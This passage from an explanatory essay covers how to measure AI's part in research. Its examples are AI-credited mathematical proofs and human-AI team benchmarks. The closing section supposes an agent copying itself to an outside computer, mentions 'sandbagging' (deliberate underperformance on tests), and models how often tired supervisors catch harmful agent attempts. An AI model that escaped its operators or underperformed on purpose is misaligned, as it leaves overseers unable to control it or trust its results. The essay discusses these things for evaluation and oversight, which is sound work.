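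In this sense, a tenfold speed-up would mean that researchers did everything ten times faster, including thinking and talking to one another. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this "serial labor acceleration" in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In the notation used for teams, it is the number s for which

f(K, L) = f(0, sL)

so people with AI and L hours achieve as much as the same people would in sL hours without it. Redwood thought even a factor of 4 very unlikely when Anthropic appeared to suggest it for its model Mythos.

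In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's figure of 10, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the starting estimate. Under the simplified assumptions above, researchers must be 2.6 times as fast for a company to progress 1.3 times as fast, and 25 times as fast for it to progress 3 times as fast.

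Anthropic revised its policy after readers noticed that the threshold in version 3 could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity. In the example above, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the company's overall speed by only about 21%.

### Measuring the research directly

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures because no single one captures how far AI has automated research. Companies could run trials of people and AI on research tasks, or record how researchers divide their time. If researchers spent less time writing code and more time checking it, that would suggest AI had taken over some of the work while people still supervised it. Companies could also track how many researchers they employ and what share of their research budget goes on capital such as computers. These figures are easy to collect, but a rising capital share might only mean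 that chips cost more.

Output is also easy to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the number of lines of code each of the company's engineers produced per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In its review of the February report, METR recommended tracking how efficiently new algorithms use computing power, which is closer to the goal of the research.

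Other proposed measures concern control rather than speed. A company could list what its AI systems have permission to do, record when it uses them for important decisions, and later check how many of their errors reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues would worry most if important uses and missed errors rose together. They also suggest asking safety researchers and capabilities researchers separately how much AI helps them, because a company could become more dangerous if AI speeds up its safety work less than its capabilities work, even if everyone is more productive.

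Another useful check would be how a company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had planned to examine this at Anthropic, but the company dropped that part of the investigation before METR had reached a conclusion. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures on computing use confidentially, perhaps combining them across the industry. This would address much of Anthropic's concern about helping its rivals, although combined figures could not show which company was speeding up.

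## 2025 to 2026: mathematical results credited to AI alone

METR had to guess how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. Mathematicians now have the same difficulty judging how much of an individual proof came from AI. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but not who thought of it. Since 2025, much of the credit and most of the headlines have depended on whether AI found the proof without help.

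### An Olympiad medal and its conditions

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the lowest score that earned gold. About 10% of the 641 human contestants also won gold, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. A year earlier, DeepMind's system had solved four problems and needed two to three days, while the 2025 models kept to the students' time limit.

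Terence Tao, a mathematician and former Olympiad gold medalist, warned that such a score means little unless we know the conditions under which it was achieved. He imagined a team leader who gives six students days instead of hours, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, and lets the students use textbooks and talk to one another. The leader gives them hints when they are stuck, submits only their best answer, and quietly withdraws the team if nobody solves anything. Students who would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold this way.

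Selecting the best of several attempts can greatly improve the result. Suppose each of the six students has a 20% chance of solving a problem. If they work independently and the leader can recognise a correct proof, the team's chance is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* notes that AI models often use the same strategy. The Olympiad's president said that the organisers could not validate the companies' methods or check whether any person had been involved.

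The two models that scored 35 were also prepared differently. OpenAI's model worked without tools or the internet, and three former medallists graded its proofs, according to Scientific American. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that Google gave its model a collection of solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. This was human help that the score doesn't show, though it was hardly cheating, since students study old solutions too.

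### Ten thousand agents and the people directing them

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started, which is equivalent to up to 100 years of work by a single agent.

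Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* called the agents "autonomous" and, in the same sentence, described them as under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions are fair. The staff did much of what Tao's team leader does:

- They set agents to work on every open Millennium problem after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of them.
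- They gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, some asking for a proof that the flow stays smooth and others for a blowup.
- They also set easier problems. When nearly 100 agents solved one of these, showing blowup in the Euler equations, which leave out friction, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
- They used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

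By OpenAI's account, the staff wrote none of the proof. But they decided what the agents worked on and what each group knew.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, disputes the credit. He had spent about a year on related equations with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but collaborated with him privately. They used language models to extend the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Those two had seen that the outside force, which most experts leave out of the equations, might produce a blowup. By 15 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof for the Euler equations with a force, according to Scientific American. Tao (2026) noted that this proof, too, contained "significant AI input".

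Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, that almost nobody else was trying the forced route, and that OpenAI started only after it heard of their progress. He says OpenAI first told him that the model had been given only the problem statement, and that he learned of the team's other work later in the conversation. He does not accuse the company of using the drafts, but says he got no answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on them.

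OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. In its announcement, the company said it was unlikely but not impossible that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* notes that no independent process has tested either side's account.

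Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes resembled the pair's, while its method for Euler did not. The resemblance is weak evidence of copying, because the agents could read stored web pages and may have started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, and because the official problem allows a force in the versions that ask for a blowup. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, the agents probably drew on those two mathematicians' work, and a rumour about two others prompted the attempt.

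### From "AI-light" to "no human input"

Human involvement in other 2026 results varied widely. Tao (2026) called one September paper on the Euler equations "relatively AI-light" because its researchers had used AI mainly for secondary tasks such as searching the literature. He evidently meant only language models by "AI", since a neural network had found the researchers' candidate for a blowup.

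Buckmaster and Alpöge used much more. On 20 November they released a proof that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026) reported "heavy AI usage" in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and described a strategy that experts had thought might work: compute an approximate solution, then prove that an exact one lies close to it.

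A mathematician can also steer agents that do most of the searching. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) reports that Carlo Pagano guided a team of Google DeepMind's agents to a proof of one case of the conjecture, which predicts how often, and in what way, unique factorisation into primes fails in certain number systems.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. The method makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the network's size. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

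3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Researchers had assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with "no human input", and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The model used 14 million tokens, or short pieces of text, to find the algorithm, while OpenAI's agents had used about 9,000 times as many on Navier–Stokes.

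### Declaring who did what

Mathematicians have begun to propose rules for reporting all this. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, recommend that authors disclose AI's part at four stages: formulating the problem, finding the solution, verifying it and explaining it. Applied to some of this year's results, their scheme gives a more useful picture than one label for the whole proof. (Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.)

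| Result | Who posed the problem | Who found the proof | Who or what checked it | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, no force | People | People and AI | Lean | People and AI, unfinished |
| Navier–Stokes, with force | People | AI, with people directing | Lean | AI |
| Cheapest network | People | AI, for the main ideas | People | People |
| 3-SAT | People | AI | Lean | People and AI |

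*Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026) includes a table showing, for each part of the paper, what the AI produced and what the human mathematician chose, repaired or supplied. It also gives an estimate that AI supplied about 80% of the useful content, but does not treat this figure as a measurement. That is sensible, since nobody knows how to weigh a definition against a proof. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026) instead proposes numbered levels of AI use. At level 4, authors would have to identify the generated sections and name a responsible person.

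Hexagon, the website that published the 3-SAT paper, gave it the standard labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". The second label indicates whether anybody can follow the result, which a machine-only score never does.

The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, asks mathematicians to include a section on the tools and computing they used, and to keep credit and responsibility with people. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) goes further and would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer had verified the proof. That rule would probably delay publication of Alpöge's November proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He generated the proof with an internal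 AI model, and it exists only as an enormous Lean file.

All these schemes rely on authors to report AI's contribution honestly, but authors have reasons not to. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) warns that if mathematicians automatically devalue theorems found with AI, they will penalise people who admit using it. Academics may therefore understate the AI's share of the work. AI companies may instead understate the human share, because "no human input" is a more impressive claim. Publishing the full record of prompts would help with both problems, though it would not show what a model had learned in training.

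Benchmark organisers can avoid some of this by setting the conditions themselves. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, collects research problems whose solutions the contributors know but have never posted online. In its second batch, experts refereed four AI systems' answers to ten problems. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced an acceptable proof, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This is better evidence than a company's announcement, because readers also learn about the failures.

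### Hidden work or a shrinking share

The best evidence on how much people contributed comes from two older problems. In 3SUM, a computer must decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. In all-pairs shortest paths, it must find the shortest route between every two points of a network with n points. Textbook methods take about n² steps for the first problem and n³ for the second. According to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), researchers widely believed nobody could lower either exponent, and they had tied the difficulty of dozens of other problems to these two.

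In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a million numbers, the first change saves about 1% of the steps, all else being equal, so its importance is theoretical. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams removed unnecessary parts, added missing citations, replaced a randomized method with a deterministic one, and extended the result.

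Vassilevska Williams recognised the model's approach. She and a student, Shyan Akmal, had tried it on other cases without success, and Akmal's notes had sat untouched since March 2023. She gave the notes and two published papers to two public Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Each model completed the crucial step in under half an hour. After a second prompt, each had enough for both results to follow by known arguments. When she withheld the notes, neither model managed the first step in three attempts.

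This is a rare direct test of a human contribution, and the notes seem to have been decisive for these models. But the numbers are very small, and she already knew which old paper contained the missing piece. The internal model apparently found the approach without the unpublished notes, so this particular help was unnecessary for a stronger model.

The test therefore gives some support to both sides of the argument about the machine-only label. On one side, the label leaves out work that people did before and after the proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls that the hard part of one of his theorems was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the right definitions, after which the proof was straightforward. That is one mathematician's example, but people had already sensed what to prove and found the definitions for every problem in the table above.

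De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that OpenAI has not really solved Navier–Stokes, because a solution must include a proof that mathematicians can understand and use. This stretches the word "solved", since the question had a definite answer and OpenAI proved it. But they are right that mathematicians wanted such a proof. Tao (2026) wrote five days before the announcement that the answer would not transform weather forecasting or climate modelling, and worried that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

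The human share of finding proofs is falling. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a case that was news in early 2026, when AI produced a Lean proof for number 728 on a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős and a person then rewrote it in readable form. By October, a model had refuted a central assumption of computer science with no reported help. Companies publicise their successes more than their failures, so these cases exaggerate how reliably models can find such proofs, but they do show that it is possible.

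"AI alone" is becoming an accurate description of how some proofs are found once somebody has stated the problem. It leaves out human contributions to the rest of a mathematical advance, just as "Deep Blue beat Kasparov" left out the grandmasters who had advised IBM. The human share could keep shrinking, as it did in chess. But chess has a fixed goal, while mathematicians must also decide which problems are worth solving, and none of these results tests whether a machine can do that well. First Proof graded only the machines' answers in its second batch. It could at least measure the human share of proving by also giving its unpublished problems to mathematicians working with the same systems and grading their answers.

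## 2022 to 2026: proposals to score teams, and the objections

Since 2022 several groups of researchers have argued that tests of people working with AI should become as routine as benchmarks. They usually start by complaining that the field measures machines alone. That is an exaggeration, because some well-known evaluations involve people, though few produce a team score.

### Tests that already include people

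On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models using these votes. Kulveit and colleagues cite it as a successful example of recruiting people through crowdsourcing. But a vote records which answer the visitor liked, which may differ from the one that would have helped them most. The site also doesn't record how the visitor would have managed without AI, so its ranking can't be used to calculate uplift.

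Companies also run A/B tests on live users, giving a new version of a product to some users at random and the old version to the rest, and comparing the results. This is a randomised trial of human-machine teams, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab recommends it for comparing models in real work. But both groups usually have AI, so the test measures only the difference between two versions. The company also chooses what to measure, which may be whether users come back rather than whether their work improved, and outsiders seldom see the results.

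Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, came much closer to what the reformers want. They recorded 1,015 sessions in which people used one of four language models to chat, answer questions, solve crosswords, summarise text or write metaphors. For question answering, 342 online workers took quizzes drawn from MMLU, with a model's help on only half the questions.

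People using the model TextDavinci got 69% of those questions right, and people using the other three got 48% to 54%. The models' scores when working alone did not always predict which would help people most. TextBabbage, a much smaller model, was the least accurate alone, yet people using it did best on nutrition. Lee and colleagues say that such reversals were in the minority. Each subject also had only six questions, so one or two odd questions could have produced the reversals.

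The crossword results are a better reason to distrust votes as a measure of help. People rated TextDavinci significantly more helpful than the other models, but they got significantly more letters right with it in only one of the five puzzles, and did worse with it in another. Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook fluent, confident errors for help. The programmers in METR's study were similarly mistaken in thinking that AI had sped them up.

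### Whether benchmarks change what companies build

The economic case for reform is that benchmarks influence what AI companies build, machine-only benchmarks push them towards replacing people, and replacing people concentrates income and power. Brynjolfsson set out the economics in *The Turing Trap* (2022), and both he and Kulveit's group later applied the argument to benchmarks.

There is good historical evidence that benchmarks influence academic research. Speech researchers adjusted their programs hourly to raise a score, and work on other methods stagnated after a neural network won the ImageNet competition. The evidence about companies is less direct. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of laboratories that published results selectively or adjusted prompt formats to raise their scores, and of test questions that leaked into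 training data. These studies suggest that companies care about scores, but a company can publish only its best results without changing its model.

Haupt and colleagues also worked out how a benchmark designer should weight questions if laboratories respond to the weights. In the simplest version, with one question and one way of improving at it, the best weight is

v = xw / (x + rs)

Here w is the value to society of better performance, x is how easily effort improves it, r is the laboratory's dislike of risk, and s is the amount of chance in the result. If x and rs are both 1, the question should get a weight of w/2. If s triples, the weight falls to w/4, because a cautious laboratory will not spend heavily on something that may score badly by luck.

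The formula is awkward for the reformers because people vary more than programs do, which usually makes team scores noisier. In this example, a team test three times as noisy as a machine-only test would have to be twice as valuable to society to deserve the same weight.

The same researchers compared standard benchmark questions with a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. Few questions involved the kinds of work that people wanted improved, and mathematics questions were especially unlikely to. This suggests that benchmarks do not measure what workers want from AI, but it does not show that companies build AI to match the benchmarks.

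AI companies also respond to customers, who often want to save on wages. Brynjolfsson himself notes that labour is the largest cost for almost every company, and that in 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term investment gains. If these incentives favour automation as strongly as he thinks, a new kind of benchmark could change only part of what AI companies do.

### Replacing people or helping them

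Andreas Haupt, who leads the Stanford project with Erik Brynjolfsson, argues that if researchers measure how well models do human tasks, they will improve models at those tasks instead of at working with people. This is plausible for skills that a solo test leaves out, such as asking a good question or admitting doubt. Brynjolfsson adds that replacing people makes a convenient research project, because a professor who assigns a task that people already do knows it is possible and useful. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson also used an unfortunate name, "weak AI", for machines built to help people.

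However, a model that improves at working alone usually becomes a better helper too. TextDavinci helped people most overall, and in Vaccaro and colleagues' first review, AI improved people's scores most when it was better than they were at the task. Machine-only benchmarks have therefore probably contributed a good deal to how much AI helps people, though nobody designed them for that purpose.

A deeper objection is that the same tool can help one worker and replace another. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) gives the example of the nineteenth-century knitting frame. Its operator could produce far more cloth than any craftsman, and so was "augmented", while several other workers lost their livelihoods. Gonçalves calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and poorly tested.

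A team benchmark would have given the knitting frame a high score, but a tool that makes workers more productive can still put some of them out of work. If a programmer with AI can do the work of five and the employer needs no more software than before, four of the five lose their jobs. All five keep their jobs only if demand grows fivefold. Demand does sometimes grow enough, as Brynjolfsson points out with jet engines, which greatly increased the number of passengers and miles per pilot, but people flew so much more that airlines needed more pilots. The claim that making workers more productive protects their jobs is the weakest in the argument, because neither team benchmarks nor tests of AI alone can measure how demand will respond.

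### Income and power

Brynjolfsson's claim about power is stronger. A firm that needs its workers' knowledge has to bargain with them, because it cannot buy the knowledge separately. Once the knowledge is in a machine, somebody can own it. A fully automated economy could still share its income widely, but people whose work nobody needed would be in a weak position if the owners decided to stop sharing it. He compares this with free trade, whose winners were supposed to compensate the losers and often did not.

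His historical evidence is suggestive. Median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820, which he attributes mostly to machines making workers more productive. But over the forty years before his essay, average real wages fell for Americans with only a high school education. He thinks technological change was the biggest cause, though he accepts that trade and other factors contributed.

Gonçalves questions the economic system that concentrates the gains rather than blaming Turing's test. The two positions are compatible, since Brynjolfsson also wants to change the tax system. But if the problem is who gets the income, changing taxes and ownership would address it more directly than a benchmark would.

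Brynjolfsson also argues that automation creates less value than augmentation. He imagines ancient Greeks whose machines did all their existing work. They would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but nothing like modern medicine. This argument is less convincing now, because it assumes that machines only take over work people already do, and AI has since found proofs that nobody had before. Machines that can discover new things alone make the worry about bargaining power more serious, but weaken the claim that new value depends on keeping people involved.

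A person can support testing teams without accepting this whole argument, because a hospital or a regulator has to know what people will do with a system, whatever happens to wages. Kulveit and colleagues also hope that team tests would encourage companies to build systems that explain themselves, adapt to their users and help them learn.

### Designing a test with people in it

Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and a model work together. The designer must specify who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can see and do, and how to score the result, including limits on the person's time and the model's computing. Organisers can also collect transcripts, which show how teams failed.

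A team's score depends heavily on which people are chosen. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab suggests either drawing them from a common pool or letting each entrant bring their own. Freestyle chess used the second method, which rewarded people who had practised with engines for years. That method is good for measuring how much a model can help an expert, but a pool of ordinary users would better show what most buyers will get. The lab says its own evaluations are still in preparation, so the design has no results yet.

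The most common objection is cost, which Kulveit and colleagues answer by proposing three tiers of testing. Every model would go through cheap standalone tests. Developers would then use simulated users to improve how a system works with people. Real participants would be needed only to test systems close to release or to set a baseline in a new field. This answers the objection for small updates, but not for companies that release a model every few weeks.

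Kulveit and colleagues concede that today's simulated users probably understate people's biases, tiredness, emotions and variety. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) adds that a close match between simulated and human scores would not prove that simulated users can replace real ones. The simulated users may be a different population, as people in Jakarta differ from people in New York. When a language model plays the user, no human takes part, so the result is another machine-only score. Simulations can help to find obvious faults, but only tests with people can show whether those faults matter in practice.

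For a first study with real participants, Kulveit and colleagues propose using problems reported in open-source software. There would be four conditions:

1. A person works alone.
2. An AI system works alone.
3. A person and an AI system work together at the same time.
4. A person and an AI system take turns, without having to work at the same time.

Researchers would record how many problems each group solved, how long they took and how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI. They would also test people without AI before and after, to see whether they had learned anything. This study would produce all three scores on the same tasks, which most trials do not. It is only a proposal so far, and METR's experience suggests that many programmers would refuse to be in the group without AI.

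People also differ in skill and effort, so critics expect noisy results that others cannot reproduce. Testing each person in both conditions, as TREC's organisers did, reduces the noise. Kulveit and colleagues think the most important difference may be how good people are at using AI, and suggest learning to measure that first. Good collaboration is also harder to define than a correct answer. *Futures that benchmark-driven AI cannot see* makes a similar point about safety, which depends on standards that people have to agree on. An evaluator can still count, for example, how many of the machine's errors the person caught.

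Some critics say that all this is just human-computer interaction, an established field with its own methods. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those methods rely on questionnaires, trained observers or asking people to think aloud, which would not work for a leaderboard with hundreds of anonymous entries. That is true of leaderboards, but the older methods would work very well for a single trial before release, and which academic field they came from makes no difference to a hospital.

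### Comparing people with successive models

*Cyborg evals* starts from the shortage of programmers who still work without AI. It compares these programmers to steel made before 1945, which some scientific instruments require because atomic tests left traces of radiation in later steel. It proposes comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one, as METR's pilot did.

Scoring teams could be fairly cheap. Fifty hours of work at $200 an hour would cost $10,000 for each new model. A study this small could detect only a large improvement, but large improvements matter most to a company or a regulator.

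*Cyborg evals* suggests tasks with no maximum score, such as making a program faster, running a simulated business or forecasting events, so the test stays useful as models improve. It also proposes testing each model alone on the same tasks, and repeating this over time to see whether people are contributing less.

That partly answers critics who expect team advantages to be brief, as they were in chess. If the human contribution may disappear within a few years, employers need to know when, and a test that omits people cannot show this. Uplift can also remain large after people have stopped adding anything to what the AI does alone. But the critics are right that each result will soon be out of date, and that no benchmark can preserve a job in which the person only hinders the AI.

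### Two benchmarks with results

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested 45 students and recent graduates on programming tasks with vague requirements, diagrams and badly documented old code. Each did two tasks with GitHub's Copilot assistant and two without. They solved 31.1% of tasks with Copilot (28 of 90) and 18.9% without it (17 of 90), a statistically significant difference. Copilot alone, running Claude Sonnet 4, solved 0.67% (3 of 450).

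AI scored low by design, because Luo and colleagues kept a type of task only if a baseline agent solved at most 5% of examples and every other leading model they tried solved at most 10%. A human contribution of about 30 points on tasks chosen this way is weak evidence about programming in general. The uplift of 12 points is better evidence, though Luo and colleagues also included tedious work that would slow down anyone without AI.

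CentaurEval still shows that researchers can build a test with all three scores. On the hardest tasks, people solved 23.3% with AI and 6.7% without it. About half the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, so the AI sometimes supplied the strategy. The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that later ones may solve some of these tasks alone. Anyone can check by running new models on the 450 published tasks.

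*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 322 fairly simple jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. An AI agent attempted each job, and an expert freelancer marked the result against a list of requirements. If the agent failed, it could try again with the expert's comments.

| Agent's model | Passed at first attempt | Passed after feedback | Failed jobs rescued, of those retried |
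|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Agents gained 11 to 14 percentage points after expert feedback, but they also got a second attempt. GPT-5 passed 19.6% of jobs on the first attempt and 19.0% of the jobs it retried with feedback. The jobs it had failed were probably harder than average, so it would probably have passed fewer of them without feedback. To measure how much the feedback helped, researchers would need to give some agents a second attempt without it. The study's researchers work for Upwork, which has a commercial interest in showing that freelancers remain useful.

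Yi and colleagues also give a rule for when human help is worth paying for. If the help adds c to the cost of a job and raises the chance of success by p, it pays for itself on jobs worth more than c/p. With Claude Sonnet 4, p was 0.115, so feedback that cost $10 a job would be worth buying for jobs worth more than about $87. On jobs worth less than that, a client would do better to let the agent work alone and accept more failures.

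### Machines that act without people

None of these designs would measure what an AI system could do without anyone's help or permission. Suppose an unsupervised agent could copy itself to an outside computer in 30 of 100 attempts. If a supervisor stopped every attempt during a test, the agent would never succeed. That result would be accurate for the supervised agent but dangerously reassuring about an unsupervised one, so evaluators have to remove the supervisor to measure what the agent can do.

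Close supervision is also becoming impractical. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. Ten people watching around the clock could have given each agent an average of only 3.6 seconds of attention an hour. With so little human time per agent, a machine-only score is a fairly realistic measure of the system in use.

A machine that needs no people is dangerous partly because it removes a check on harmful plans. A plan that needs thousands of people can fail because they refuse, report it or do the work badly. Brynjolfsson's argument about workers' bargaining power also applies, since people lose the power to refuse once machines can do everything without them. A team score cannot show when that has happened, so evaluators need the machine-only score.

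Machine-only tests can still understate the danger. ARC-AGI-3 showed how much a model's score can depend on the software around it, so evaluators should give an agent good tools before concluding that it cannot do something. A company may also prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, which reverses the usual incentive. Haupt and colleagues list "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, among the known ways benchmark results become distorted.

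Kulveit and colleagues point out that even driverless cars depend on people, who monitor the fleet and may have to take over when the system reaches its limits. They would measure how many errors a person supervising AI detects and how long that person can keep paying attention.

Both kinds of test matter for an agent under supervision. Suppose the agent tries something harmful in one in 1,000 tasks, and its supervisor stops 90% of these attempts. Harm then occurs in one in 10,000 tasks. If the supervisor gets tired and stops only half of the attempts, harm occurs in one in 2,000 tasks, five times as often, although the agent has not changed. A machine-only test can estimate how often the agent attempts harm, but evaluators have to test people with the agent to find out how often they stop these attempts.
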